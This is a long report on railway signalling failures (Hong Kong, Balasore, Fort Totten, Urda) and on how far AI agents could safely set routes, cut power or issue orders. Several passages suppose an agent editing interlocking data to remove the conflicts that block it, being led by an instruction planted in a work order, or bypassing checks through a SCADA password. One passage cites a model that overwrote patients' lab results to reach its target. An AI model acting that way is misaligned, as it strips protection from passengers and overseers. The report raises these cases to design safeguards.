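Railway News' *Power and Control* (2025) explains that SCADA commonly controls both traction power and tunnel fans, while a separate signalling system tracks the trains. Controlling power and fans through the same system does not guarantee that they are coordinated. During a fire alarm at a Washington station on 15 February 2024, staff restored power to one track at 12:51 p.m., while passengers were still leaving a train. The station's exhaust fans started two minutes later, and the power went off again at 1:00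 p.m., according to WMSC's *Evacuation for Life Safety Reasons at Eastern Market Station* (2025).

Some control centres already combine train and power information. Madrid's metro control centre handles both trains and energy, according to the Comunidad de Madrid. In Washington, a single program shows train movements and signals and also operates the breakers. WMSC suggested that it should also show which sections are underground or have fans. It also wanted the program to keep a breaker from closing until both the traffic controller and the power desk had completed their checks. This lock would stop even a careless operator or an AI agent from closing the breaker too early, whereas a display helps only a careful operator.

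A lock on closing breakers can be strict enough that the agent needs confirmation from every crew before it restores power, and a missing message would keep the section without power. Keeping the power off too long is also dangerous, as it was at Lewisham, so a person would need a way to override the lock.

The rule for opening breakers must be looser, because someone lying on a conductor rail needs the power off within seconds, wherever the trains are. The software could refuse a routine shutdown while a train is between stations but always allow an emergency one. An agent could still strand a train if it mistook an overheating transformer for an emergency.

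## When do the interlocks themselves let a dangerous movement through?

An interlocking can stop an agent's mistake only if its logic is right, its wiring and data match the track, and it has the correct train positions. An error in any of these can cause a wrong-side failure, which removes protection instead of stopping trains. The interlocking may then accept a dangerous request, or turn a harmless one into a dangerous movement.

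Britain changed how it designs, installs and tests signalling after the Clapham Junction accident killed 35 people. According to RAIB's *Wrong side failures of signalling* (2023), its inspectors have since investigated six incidents in which somebody misapplied the new standards or tests. Accidents in Hong Kong, India and Washington, none of which involved an AI agent, show how such failures get past testing.

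### False logic: Hong Kong, 2019

In the early hours of 18 March 2019, two metro trains collided near Central station in Hong Kong. The line was closed to passengers while the operator, MTR, tested a new signalling system. The findings come from the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by EMSD, the government department that investigated the collision.

The new system used a main computer to keep trains apart, a twin that stayed synchronised with it, and a reserve computer in case both failed. The designers copied only part of the data to the reserve computer, so that a fault in the first two would not spread to it. The reserve computer had to rebuild the rest from trackside equipment and its own database. That data included the conflict zones, such as crossovers, where only one train may be at a time.

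Because of a programming error made in July 2017, the reserve computer never rebuilt the conflict zones. When it took over, its data did not mark the crossover near Central as a place where trains could collide.

MTR was practising this takeover with 34 trains. At 2:44 a.m., one train was leaving Central over the crossover at 31 km/h while another was arriving, and ATP let both enter the crossover. The driver of the arriving train pressed the emergency stop button but still hit the other train at 19 km/h. The collision damaged three cars and derailed part of a fourth. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. The system would probably have accepted the same two movements from an agent.

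The design documents listed some of the data that the reserve computer would not receive but left out the conflict zones, so reviewers who compared the program with the documents found nothing missing. Neither the factory nor the on-line tests fully covered conflicting routes with the reserve computer in charge. After the accident, investigators ran the same scenario on simulators with the same software and the simulated trains collided too, so the contractor could have found the error by simulation before any train moved.

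MTR's independent safety assessor had warned in October 2018 that weaknesses in the contractor's safety process could lead to an unsafe incident, and in February 2019 it called the likelihood of such an incident unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening of the new system but continued the rehearsals. The assessor's task did not include deciding whether the system was ready for tests with trains. A consultancy hired by EMSD found that people had mistaken a slide presentation for permission to hold the rehearsals.

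The error came from an attempt to make the computers more independent. According to a paper submitted to LegCo, Hong Kong's legislature, the contractor discovered in June 2017 that the software did not separate the data as the design required, and introduced the error a month later while correcting this. According to another LegCo paper, MTR and the contractor later agreed to open the new system without the reserve computer. They had added the reserve computer to keep trains running when other computers failed, but it created a danger that the simpler system did not have.

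### False wiring: Balasore, 2023

At 6:56 p.m. on 2 June 2023, the Coromandel Express ran into a stationary goods train at Bahanaga Bazar station, near Balasore in eastern India. A second passenger train was involved in a side collision, according to the Commission of Railway Safety's inquiry (2026). The railway minister told the Rajya Sabha (2023), the upper house of parliament, that the accident killed 295 passengers and seriously injured 176.

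In another answer to the Rajya Sabha, the minister said the inquiry had found that the signal was green for the express to run through on the main line, but the crossover ahead was set for the loop line, where the goods train stood. The inquiry attributed this to faulty work on the signalling circuits, some done earlier and some during the replacement of an electric barrier at a level crossing.

Business Standard reports that the signalling wires met in a trackside box with out-of-date labels. In 2015 the railway approved a new wiring diagram, but nobody updated the labels in the box. In 2018 staff moved the circuit that detected the position of the points to another place in the box, again without labelling it properly. The crew replacing the barrier in 2023 did not have an approved circuit diagram for this station, according to ThePrint.

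The interlocking's logic may have been faultless. It apparently received a report that the crossover was set for the main line from a circuit that no longer showed the crossover's true position. This resembles the swapped wires at the example junction described earlier. Even if an agent had requested the right route for the express, the train would still have gone into the loop.

Checking the wires against the labels could not reveal the fault, because the labels were wrong. To find it, somebody would have had to move the crossover each way and compare the position of the rails with what the interlocking reported. Frontline quotes the inquiry's finding that the crossover had repeatedly behaved unusually, and that signalling staff could have traced the fault if the station master had reported this to them.

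The Commission of Railway Safety (2026) also lists a follow-up measure that probably stems from this accident. If a set of points reports both "normal" and "reverse", the interlocking should block all movements over it and shut down. Indian Railways has changed its standard circuit accordingly. The new rule catches contradictory reports, but the interlocking would still accept a lone false report of "normal".

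Signalling data can contain the same kind of error as wiring. *Special Investigation*, a British report, describes a newly commissioned signal whose interlocking data left out some of the axle counters on the track ahead. These devices detect trains by counting the axles that enter and leave a section. Without their readings, the signal could clear while a train was still on that track. A main contractor and two subcontractors had designed, checked and tested the data without noticing the omission. Eriksson created the same fault deliberately to test a solver.

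### False train detection: Fort Totten, 2009

On 22 June 2009, a Washington metro train struck a stationary train near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train, and sent 52 to hospital. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the collision to a track circuit that reported an occupied section as empty.

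Normally, a train's wheels keep the circuit's signal from reaching the receiver at the other end of the section. But an amplifier in this circuit's transmitter produced unwanted pulses, which reached the receiver through the metal rack that held the equipment. The pulses resembled the real signal so closely that the receiver reported the track as empty while a train stood on it.

Five days before the accident, a crew had replaced a component beside the track and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the circuit work. At this setting the false signal became strong enough to hide a train. In later tests, the circuit detected trains correctly at both 30% and 60%.

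For those five days, the circuit failed to detect almost every train. The control system sent speed commands only to sections it registered as occupied, so a train that entered this section received no command and began to stop. The operators had little reason to notice, because most trains had enough speed to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again, and brief losses of speed commands were common in heavy traffic.

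On the day of the accident, train 214 entered the section at only about 40 km/h because another train was just ahead. It stopped entirely within the 225-metre section, and the control system no longer detected it. Train 112 was following under automatic control. The system first sent it a stop command, but 39 seconds later sent a command for 55 mph (89 km/h). The operator of train 112 pressed the emergency brake too late to prevent the collision.

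Technicians tested track circuits by connecting the two rails with a wire, as a train's wheels would. After the accident, investigators found that the circuit detected the wire at the transmitter's end of the section but not in the middle. The metro should have known about this danger. In 2005, a similar fault near Rosslyn station had let one train come within about 15 metres of the train ahead, and then another within about 6 metres. The metro then ordered its technicians to test the middle of each section as well, but none of those the NTSB interviewed knew about the new test.

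The leader of the installation crew said she had tested the circuit in three places and it had worked each time. The recorded data are not enough to confirm or disprove this. A maintenance crew that came soon afterwards tested only one end. Both crews saw the section flicker between "occupied" and "empty" with no train on it. The installation crew reported this and the metro opened a repair order, but nobody acted on it before the accident.

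The control room offered no separate protection, because its screens relied on the same track circuits as ATP. The control room also received about 5,000 alarms a week for sections that falsely appeared occupied and 3,000 for sections that falsely appeared empty. The software classed these alarms as minor and deleted them automatically. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know a collision was imminent.

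### When two checks fail together

Suppose an agent's software checks whether the track ahead is clear before each route request. If it gets that information from the interlocking, one false reading defeats both layers of protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The controllers on the Cambrian line had the same problem when their screen showed speed restrictions as in place but trains were not receiving them. Multiplying the failure rates of two layers gives the wrong result if the layers can fail for the same reason.

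The kind of independence a check needs depends on what is false.

| Accident | What was false | What a second check would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | The computer's list of places where trains could conflict | A separately prepared list; it could have used the same train positions |
| Balasore | The reported position of the crossover | A separate sensor or camera on the points, or somebody looking at them |
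| Fort Totten | The report that a section was empty | A position report from the stationary train, or a record of where it had last been |

In Hong Kong, a separately programmed check could have caught the error using the system's own data, because the error concerned the crossover, not the trains. At Fort Totten, even a well-written new program would have sent train 112 forward if it relied only on the current reading of the faulty circuit.

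Past readings can sometimes reveal that a track circuit has failed to detect a train. After the near-collisions in 2005, engineers in Washington wrote a program that searched the recorded data for sections that showed as empty less than three seconds after the next one showed as occupied. No train of normal length could leave a section that quickly, so the circuit had probably lost it. The engineers recommended running the program every month, but a manager later found no records that anyone had done so. ATP did not use past readings, so it could not detect that a train had disappeared. An agent's software could store these readings and block any command to send a train towards the place where another had disappeared.

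Independent design is difficult because people often work from the same documents. If an interlocking's control table omits a conflict and a programmer writes the agent's check from that table, the check will omit it too. EMSD's consultancy judged that the software assessors in Hong Kong were not independent enough, although they came from a different group within the supplier. Tang (2019) adds in a blog post, *18 march 2019 twl mtr crash report*, that all three computers used the same hardware and common software. If this is correct, the designers had separated some of the data but left the computers open to the same software faults.

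A second language model that checks the first could have a similar weakness. It may have learned from much the same texts and so might misread an ambiguous rule in the same way. It will probably also receive the same description of the track.

A railway has to decide in advance what to do when independent sources disagree. The safest rule is to hold the train until a person has found out which source is right. The Washington metro had 8,000 alarms a week, or nearly 50 an hour, so stopping trains for each one would have brought the metro to a halt. A railway would have to repair unreliable detectors before using this rule, or its staff would probably learn to override it.

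### AI that prepares signalling data

AI can also affect an interlocking or ATP before any train runs, by helping to write or check their data.

In 2019, a high-speed train running under ETCS in France passed through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h, according to *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*. French accident investigators later recommended using formal proof tools when assessing how railways validate ETCS data. The paper comes from the French company CLEARSY, which is building a system for such checks with help from the language model Claude.

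Engineers express each requirement in B, a mathematical language based on sets, logic and arithmetic. One rule concerns balises, devices between the rails that send data to passing trains. For any two balises b₁ and b₂ in the same group and on the same stretch of track, it requires:

|position(b₁) − position(b₂)| ≥ 5 m

A solver tests every such pair in the data and reports any that are too close together. The result does not depend on how convincing the language model's explanation sounds.

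The language model drafts the rules from the text of the ETCS specifications and has helped write the programs that convert the data. The solver decides whether the data satisfy the rules. An engineer checks that each rule has the same meaning as the specification, and examines any violation before anyone changes the data. The rules need checking because the drafts contained plausible errors. Some mixed up a position measured along one stretch of track with a position on the whole network, and some distance rules covered more cases than they should have.

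CLEARSY identified 147 rules in four parts of the specifications. Only 43 can be tested with a model of the track layout. The other 104 concern matters such as the exact content of messages, the behaviour of the onboard computer and operating procedures, so the solver cannot catch an error that only these rules would reveal. The project had formalised 22 of the 43 testable rules and had also written 60 rules based on engineering practice and the consistency of the data.

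In the main test, the team applied 42 rules to a database with planted errors. The database violated seven rules, and all the violations matched planted errors. It satisfied another 28. The remaining seven rules applied to nothing in the database, and the solver reported them separately instead of counting them as passed. The team also ran three rules on an ordinary database for a small single-track layout and found no violations. All the data came from CLEARSY's own demonstrations, so the tests show that the method can work but not how many errors it would miss on a real line.

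The paper's main example of the protection working is a correctly formatted simulation file, written by Claude, that the simulator refused to load. According to another passage, the file lacked two checksums, which are codes calculated from a file's contents. The refusal was correct, but it is weak evidence that the system would catch a wrong speed limit in a file with valid checksums.

If the language model also suggests changes to the track data, as CLEARSY proposes, the same mistake could affect both the data and the rules. If the model misread a clause of the specification both when drafting a rule and when proposing the data, the two would agree and the solver would find no violation. The engineer's review would then be the only independent check. In its ordinary work, CLEARSY already requires an engineer other than the designer to review the rules, but it has not yet published how many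 of the model's errors the reviewers found. Using different models for the rules and the data might help, though people would still have to compare the rules with the specification.

The solver also checks the data only against the rules, not against the railway itself. If a surveyor records a downhill gradient as level track, the data may satisfy every rule and still make ETCS start braking too late. The solver could not have found the wiring fault at Balasore either, because the fault was in a box beside the track.

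### Why a route-setting agent should not be able to change the data

A solver and an engineer can take days to check signalling data drafted by an AI tool. An agent that requests routes needs an answer within seconds, and it is safe to connect largely because the interlocking can reject unsafe requests. If the agent could also edit the interlocking's data, it could remove the conditions that cause those requests to be rejected.

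Suppose the interlocking rejects a route because its data list a conflict with another route. The agent concludes that the entry is a mistake, deletes it and sends the request again. It might be right, but the model that overwrote patients' laboratory results to reach its target also claimed it was correcting a mistake. A bad route request usually affects one or two trains, but deleting a genuine conflict would expose every later train to it. The edit would also invalidate the safety proof. Somebody who planted a false instruction in a work order could use the agent to weaken the protection permanently.

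In CLEARSY's design, the language model can read the data and propose changes through a logged interface, but the approved rules and files are outside its control. The interface also includes commands that update and delete records in the simulator's database. Those commands are reasonable for a practice copy, but an agent in a control centre should have no connection that lets it change live data. An instruction not to use such a connection would be a much weaker safeguard, because the agent might lose or misinterpret it.

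The same restriction should cover other ways of altering the protection. In Hong Kong, the error had no effect until the reserve computer took over, and in Washington a change in transmitter power was enough to leave a train undetected. An agent that sets routes should therefore not be able to switch between safety computers, restart them or adjust trackside equipment.

The agent could still read the data and report anything suspicious, such as a crossover that behaves oddly or a train that disappears from detection between two sections. The reports should go to signalling engineers who can inspect the equipment and close the line if necessary. At Balasore, nobody told the signalling staff about the crossover, and in Washington, nobody acted on the repair order for the faulty circuit for five days.

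## What happens when automatic protection is down and trains move on instructions?

Most failures of train protection are safe at first, because the trains stop and the staff know what has broken. The danger comes afterwards, when controllers have to restart the trains without the system that stopped them. In this degraded operation, a controller tells the driver by radio or telephone that the train may proceed, and there may be no equipment to block that permission. If an AI agent gave these permissions, its mistakes would reach the driver directly.

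### How trains restart after a failure

In Spain, the permission is a *telefonema*, a formal order that the controller logs and the driver also writes down, according to El Español's *Los investigadores creen que "la cadena de averías, instrucciones y acciones* (2026). Before giving it, the controller has to find out where the trains are and whether the next block section (a stretch of line that normally only one train may occupy) is free.

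The usual precaution is to make the driver proceed on sight, slowly enough to stop short of anything on the track. Spain limits trains running this way to 40 km/h. By the simplified braking formula used earlier, a train needs about 120 m to stop from 40 km/h and more than 2 km from 200 km/h, which is much further than a driver can usually see.

Some automatic protection often remains. The high-speed line from Madrid to Seville uses LZB, an ATP system that continuously sends trains their permitted speed through a cable beside the track. If LZB fails, trains run under lineside signals, a mode known by its Spanish initials BSL, with a simpler system called ASFA as backup. ASFA sends information to the train only at certain locations next to signals. Infobae's *Accidente tren de Toledo* (2026) reports that ASFA allows trains to run at up to 200 km/h and does not by itself stop a train that a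 controller has authorised to pass a red signal.

### Urda, 28 October 2026

Two high-speed trains collided on this line near Urda, in the province of Toledo, after LZB failed. No AI agent was involved. The conversations below come from leaked recordings. Unions consider the recordings partial and out of context, and a judge in Madrid is investigating the leak, according to OKDIARIO's *Una juez abre diligencias por la filtración de los audios de Adif*.

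Train 6076, run by the private operator Iryo, left Madrid at 7:54 a.m. with 147 passengers. Train 2080, an AVE run by the state operator Renfe, followed six minutes later. The AVE carried 397 passengers according to Renfe, but 379 according to the investigators' first report.

At 8:31 a.m., LZB failed on a 63 km stretch with six trains on it. The AVE's driver reported the fault to infrastructure manager Adif's control centre at Atocha station in Madrid. Sur in English's *Urda accident AVE train driver received instructions to 'resume at normal speed'* (2026) reconstructs the calls. The controller already knew about the fault. He asked the driver to wait while he consulted colleagues, then said they were getting confused because somebody was about to repair the system.

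The staff had to choose between two standard orders, "LZB 3", which limits the train to 40 km/h, and "LZB 4", which allows normal speed. In a recording published in Telecinco's *Las lagunas de la versión de Óscar Puente* (2026), they settle on LZB 4. At 8:36 the controller told the AVE's driver to switch LZB off and on again and resume under the lineside signals at normal speed. The driver asked, "At normal speed?" and the controller said yes.

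The Iryo was ahead on the same track and still moving slowly. It stopped at the entry signal for Urda at 8:38, according to recorder data reported in Telecinco's *La maquinista del Iryo alertó a sus pasajeros del peligro* (2026). At 8:41 its driver called Atocha and said where her train was and that she had not regained the LZB transmission. The controller gave her the same order the AVE had received, and the call ended without anyone confirming that her train could move.

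The AVE was probably still stationary too. Sur in English's *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (2026) puts its first clear movement at 8:43, seven minutes after the order. Four minutes later it was averaging 214 km/h. These figures suggest it started about 25 to 30 km behind the Iryo.

At 8:48 the Iryo's driver called again. She could not restart LZB on her train, so she was still at the signal. The controller told her that was no problem and to go when she could. Staff in the room then talked about her train's faulty equipment, but the released recordings contain no warning to the AVE. At 8:50 the Iryo was still failing its functional tests, and the company asked its maintenance department for help. A minute later the AVE was about 8 km away, at a calculated speed of 236 km/h, which is above ASFA's limit. That speed was calculated from positions and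 times and still has to be compared with the train's recorder.

The AVE hit the back of the Iryo at 8:53:12, at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h. The impact pushed the stationary train to 47 km/h within three seconds. The collision killed 69 people, including the AVE's driver, and injured more than 200.

Other trains were still in danger. At 8:59 the Iryo's driver reported overhead wires on the track and told her passengers to stay on board. Her company asked Atocha to cut the power and stop traffic on the neighbouring line, and repeated the request at 9:03. Adif ordered traffic to stop at 9:12. A train from Seville had set off towards the site on the other track about a minute before the collision, and stopped roughly 2 km away.

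### The driver who refused the order

The controllers also told the driver of another Iryo train, number 6011, to resume at normal speed. This train was heading to Madrid and was about 50 km from the site. Its driver answered that it had to run on sight, not at normal speed. The controller immediately agreed and corrected the order, according to the transport minister's account in El Español's *Puente describe el caos del control de Adif* (2026). Sur in English reports that investigators have confirmed the driver's refusal.

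Two drivers doubted the same instruction. The driver of 6011 stated the rule and got the order changed. The AVE's driver asked a question and accepted the answer he was given. On 10 November the government approved a decree that allows safety staff to stop a train, or refuse to start one, if there is a grave and imminent risk. They must report it without delay, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno aprueba un decreto que faculta a maquinistas a parar* (2026). The decree helps a driver who recognises the danger, but the AVE's driver may not have known that a train was standing ahead of him.

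### What the investigators have established

AITAT, Spain's independent accident investigation authority, published its first findings on 29 October. Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) reports that the LZB fault began at 8:31, that trains then ran under lineside signals on orders given by telephone, and that the AVE struck a train standing at signal E242. AITAT wrote that a chain of faults, instructions and actions may have led to the collision, and that the necessary safety barriers had not operated. La Voz de Galicia's *Transportes elimina las referencias a la «cadena de averías»* (2026) reports that the paragraph containing this statement was missing from the English version on the transport ministry's website.

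The minister at the time, Óscar Puente, called the controller's order inexplicable. He said the signal was red and the block section was occupied. He also said the screens were working and showed every train's position, 16 controllers were in the room, and the one who gave the order was only two hours into his shift. Infobae's *El operario de Adif que dio al AVE la orden de avanzar* (2026) adds that the controller declined to testify to the Civil Guard. The unions blame staff shortages, heavy workloads and missed breaks, according to El Español's *Los controladores cargan contra el presidente de Adif por callar* (2026).

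AITAT has not confirmed what the controller could see on his screen, and accounts differ on which equipment was working. Adif's first incident record listed four faults: LZB, the train radio, intermittent information from the track circuits and a loss of voltage near Urda. The ministry says the radio worked, and that the collision itself caused the loss of voltage and made the second track show as occupied (Telecinco's *El informe de Transportes sobre Urda* (2026)). By 26 November the record no longer appeared in Adif's internal system, according to Libertad Digital's *Desaparece del sistema de Adif el primer parte de incidencia del accidente* (2026). If the track circuits were unreliable before the collision, the screens may have been wrong, and an AI agent using the same data would have been misled too.

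Officials have not yet explained why the lineside signals and ASFA did not stop the AVE. Telecinco says a red signal had changed to let the Iryo pass, so nothing braked the AVE minutes later. This is hard to reconcile with the minister's account of a red signal, unless the two accounts refer to different signals or different times. The logs that AITAT collected from the interlocking at Urda should settle the question.

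The investigation is still at an early stage. On 26 and 27 November, AITAT sent one maritime and one aviation investigator to the site to help its three rail investigators look for missed evidence. Six of the 15 posts in its rail branch are vacant, and on 2 December the line had no reopening date, according to El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026). AITAT generally has a year to publish its final report. The judge in a separate, ongoing criminal investigation allowed Adif to repair the track only if it documents the damage and every part it replaces.

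### An earlier warning at Cuenca

Spain's rail investigators had already warned about this weakness. On 25 June 2024, a driver at Cuenca misread a signal and passed it without permission. ETCS braked the train automatically. Neither the driver nor the controller realised why it had stopped, and the controller authorised the driver to continue.

The investigators concluded that checks that the track was clear could fail because they depended entirely on human judgement. El Español's *La CIAF exigió en 2024 reforzar el sistema y los protocolos* (2026) reports that they asked for technical measures. Adif later issued an instruction, in force since February 2025, that requires the block section to be free of trains before a train resumes under lineside signals. The same requirement applies to certain LZB failures. The instruction was still a written rule, and the controller at Urda was able to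 break it when giving an order.

LZB had failed in March, July and September 2026, according to Libertad Digital. Its replacement, ETCS, was due by the spring, but the government now expects it in early 2027.

### Shanghai, 27 September 2011

A similar accident happened on Line 10 of the Shanghai metro. Work on cables cut the power to signalling equipment at Xintiandi station, and controllers switched to telephone block. Under this method, staff at one station let a train leave only after staff at the next station confirm by phone that the line between them is clear.

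The official investigation found that the controllers had ordered telephone block without locating every train in the affected area. Staff at the receiving station then accepted a train without properly checking that the line was clear. The train hit another standing in the tunnel. More than 270 people were injured, but nobody died.

Telephone block already requires two people to agree, and in Shanghai both agreed to a dangerous movement. A second person adds protection only if they check where the trains are independently of the first person.

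### Spain's double-verification guidance

On 3 November, Puente announced eight safety measures. One was to require a second controller to approve every critical decision after automatic systems have failed. Another was to run trains between Madrid and Seville every 10 to 15 minutes instead of every five, according to El Español's *Transportes bajará frecuencias de trenes entre Madrid y Sevilla* (2026). Puente resigned later that day.

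The state rail safety agency, AESF, turned the second approval into guidance on 13 November. El Español's *Seguridad Ferroviaria impulsa la doble validación en el control del tráfico* (2026) lists the operations that need it:

- passing a signal at stop, or the end of a movement authority
- using telephone block in place of the normal system
- temporarily running trains in both directions on a track
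- track work, incidents with trains and temporary speed restrictions
- sending off a train where there is no exit signal, or one that track circuits may not detect.

The second person has to approve the operation before the controller issues the order. An auditable record must show who approved it, when, and with what details. Infrastructure managers have six months to send AESF a plan covering the extra staff, temporary measures until those staff are hired, and tools such as electronic order logs and checklists.

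It is uncertain whether a second approval would have prevented the collision at Urda. In the recording, the controller seems to ask someone whether LZB 4 is the right order and to accept the answer. Telecinco also reports that neither his assistant nor his supervisor reacted as the AVE approached the Iryo on the screens. A second approval would have helped if the second person had had to look up the Iryo's position and the speed limit, but someone asked only whether LZB 4 was correct might well have said yes too.

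AESF also announced stricter rules for LZB failures, which apply only to the southern corridor because no other Spanish line still uses LZB. If the next section is free, the train may restart at no more than 40 km/h. If another train may be standing there, the approaching train must stop completely, and may then proceed only on the controller's order, on sight and at 40 km/h (RTVE's *La Agencia Estatal de Seguridad Ferroviaria anuncia nuevos protocolos* (2026)).

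### The planned AI agent

Puente's plan also included an AI agent and a digital replica of the rail network. According to OKDIARIO's *La solución de la IA que Puente se sacó de la manga*, they would supervise the system, anticipate scenarios, detect anomalies and monitor conversations between drivers and controllers. Puente said he knew of no other railway with such a system and that Spain was entering unknown territory.

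Puente described a monitor, although he called it an agent. It would warn controllers and make their decisions easier, but nothing in the announcement gives it authority to move trains. La Voz de Galicia's *El ADIF recurrirá a la inteligencia artificial y a un doble controlador* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no timetable and did not specify which decisions the system could supervise. The same plan includes a more conventional program for the control centres, with automatic alerts, electronic order logs, checklists and a clearer display of trains and tracks.

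Carlos Cuerpo has since replaced Puente as minister. The double verification has moved ahead through AESF, but neither the ministry nor Adif appears to have announced a supplier, budget or start date for the AI agent.

A monitor of this kind could have detected the conflict at Urda by transcribing and comparing two calls. At 8:36 the controller ordered one train to proceed at normal speed, and at 8:41 the driver of another reported that she was standing ahead of it on the same track. To be useful, the monitor would also have needed a way to get the AVE stopped, because the people in the control room had heard the same calls and did not act.

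### What an agent in the controller's place would have needed

Suppose an AI agent had been responsible for the orders that morning. It would have needed the following facts.

| Fact | Was it available? |
|---|---|
| LZB had failed on this stretch | Yes, from 8:31 |
| The section ahead had to be free of trains | Yes, in Adif's instruction |
| The Iryo was ahead of the AVE at 8:36 | On the screens, according to the minister; AITAT is still investigating |
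| The Iryo was standing at Urda's entry signal | Yes, from its driver's call at 8:41 |
| The Iryo could not restart LZB | Yes, from the call at 8:48 |
| The AVE had started to move | Probably on the screens, from about 8:43 |
| The lineside signals would not stop the AVE | Unknown |

At 8:36 the Iryo's driver had not yet called, so an agent's decision would have depended on whether the screens were correct. If they were, it could have refused the order by applying Adif's instruction. If not, it would have needed to ask each driver for a position before letting any train move. Asking the drivers of six trains takes a few minutes, and nothing that morning justified skipping it.

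By 8:41 the agent would have had a spoken report that did not depend on the track circuits. The AVE was probably still stationary, so withdrawing its order would only have delayed it. After the call at 8:48, five minutes still remained before the collision. By the simplified formula, a train at 236 km/h needs about 3.3 km to stop, a distance it covers in 50 seconds at that speed. If an instruction to brake had reached the AVE's driver by about 8:52, it would probably have prevented the collision.

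The agent would also have had to treat the driver's question, "At normal speed?", as a warning. A safe response would be to recheck the order from the beginning, including the position of the train ahead. An agent that just repeated its last answer, perhaps with a fluent explanation, could be even more convincing than the controller was. The agent could safely accept any driver's request to go more slowly, but should not accept a request to go faster without independent evidence.

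### A rule that would have blocked the order

The order at Urda broke two simple conditions. Written in the same way as the interlocking rules for the example junction, they are:

order to proceed(train, section) → clear(section)

normal speed(train) → LZB working(train)

The first condition matches Adif's instruction and depends on correct information about the track, which is one of the points in dispute. The second depends only on a fact that everyone in the control room had known since 8:31, and it would have blocked the order even if the Iryo had been missing from the screens. At 40 km/h, the AVE would have covered less than 7 km by 8:53, and its driver could have stopped on seeing the Iryo.

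An electronic order form could enforce both conditions without a learned model. While LZB was down, the form would not include normal speed as an option. It would also block the order until the section showed as clear, or require a separate procedure for approaching a stationary train.

The form would have to take the status of LZB from the train's own equipment. According to El Español, early information from the investigation indicated that someone in the control centre assumed LZB had recovered. If a controller or an agent could confirm the recovery by ticking a box, one who made the same assumption would tick it, and the rule would fail.

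The rule would cause long delays. A train that starts 25 to 30 km behind another takes about 40 minutes to reach it at 40 km/h. If several trains were affected, passengers could spend hours on board, and controllers would be under pressure to find an exception. An agent with a punctuality target might look for one too, so it should not be able to change the form.

### Should an AI agent be allowed to give these orders?

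The best argument for such an agent is that degraded operation gives controllers too much to do at once. At Atocha they had to find the right order, speak to several drivers and keep track of who had permission to move. An agent could take every call as it came in, compare each new report with all the orders already given, and notice after five minutes that a train had not moved as expected. When the driver of 6011 corrected his order, an agent could have immediately checked the orders to other trains for the same wording. It could also work through a slow procedure without getting impatient, and passengers would benefit if that let trains restart safely sooner.

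The agent can provide most of these advantages without issuing the orders. It can gather train positions, draft an order and warn about a contradiction while a controller remains responsible for authorising the train to move. The agent would still have to do this well, because controllers may check a finished draft less carefully than an order they write themselves.

The arguments for barring an agent from giving the orders itself are stronger. In normal operation, interlocking and ATP protect the train from an agent's mistakes. After a failure, the driver may be the only remaining check, and the AVE's driver questioned the order but obeyed it. An agent could also spread an error faster than a person. At Urda, at least three drivers received the order to resume normal speed, one call at a time. An agent that misread the rule could have called all the drivers at once, leaving less time to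 warn the others if one driver objected.

Such an agent would also be difficult to test, because each failure leaves a different combination of equipment working and the fault may affect the agent's own data. Anyone who wanted to give it this authority would have to show that it can recognise when its information about the railway is incomplete. Even the investigators at Urda still don't know exactly which signals and track circuits were giving correct information.

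A sensible rule would let the agent ask any train to stop but never authorise one to start. Under this rule, the agent could have sent the AVE a stop message at 8:41 or 8:48 without waiting for a controller to agree. False alarms would delay trains and could strand one in a tunnel, so a controller should be able to cancel a stop message, but only after checking with the drivers concerned. The controller would then use the order form to let the train move again, and the form would still not allow normal speed until LZB was working.

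## What can checks in the agent's own software add?

The order form that would have rejected normal speed at Urda is a platform-level check, because it acts before an order reaches the railway. Such checks are also useful in normal operation because they can use data that the interlocking and ATP lack, such as which train is standing at a signal, whether a crew has finished its work, or how many trains are in a section whose power the agent is about to cut.

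Checks in the agent's own software work only if the agent has no other way to reach the railway. An agent that also had a password for the SCADA terminal could bypass all of them. According to *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, CLEARSY's tool for ETCS data avoids this problem because the language model can reach the simulator's database only through a single interface.

### From the agent's request to the equipment

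The agent first chooses a command from a fixed list and fills in the details, as in "request route A–B for train 4512". It cannot send free text to the interlocking. The railway can omit commands that set shunt routes, edit signalling data or remove speed restrictions. The fixed list is probably the strongest check as well as the simplest, because it works even when the data about the railway are wrong.

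The list of commands an agent may use can also shrink when conditions get worse. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "autonomy envelope" for agents built on language models. The envelope sets how much autonomy the agent has, which commands it may use, and how long it may act before a checkpoint. If automatic train protection failed, for example, the agent might be allowed to send only the message that tells a train to stop.

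*Autonomous Operation Trajectory Planning for Maglev Train* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for magnetic-levitation trains that keeps the language model away from the controls. The system has organisation, interface and action layers, and the model is excluded from the action layer. The model turns a task written in ordinary language into a driving strategy. It planned appropriately in tests with a simulated train, but a bad strategy in a valid format could still reach the action layer, so that layer needs its own limits.

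Once the agent has filled in the form, the software checks that the signals and the train exist and that every value is within its range. This catches an invented track or a speed of 200 km/h on a line with a maximum of 160. It does not catch a track that exists but is the wrong one, though asking for redundant information helps. If the agent has to name the train as well as the signals, the software can compare the train number with its record of which train is at signal A.

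Fixed rules then test the command against the current state of the railway. The wording of a command is not enough to judge it by. In Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, agents repaired faults in a simulated computer network, and the same command could repair the network or damage it, depending on its state. A rule for traction power could be:

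open routinely(breaker) → no train between stations(section) ∧ age(position data) < 2 s

The software should read the train positions itself instead of relying on the agent's description of them. If the data are missing or too old, it should refuse the routine command.

Rules cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, so the next step is to simulate the agent's plan. Du and Chan suggest testing a language model's proposals in a digital twin, a simulation that runs in step with the real plant. If a plan fails in the simulation, the agent receives the failure as a counterexample and can try again. The counterexample might show, for instance, that two trains accelerating together would overload the substation that feeds them.

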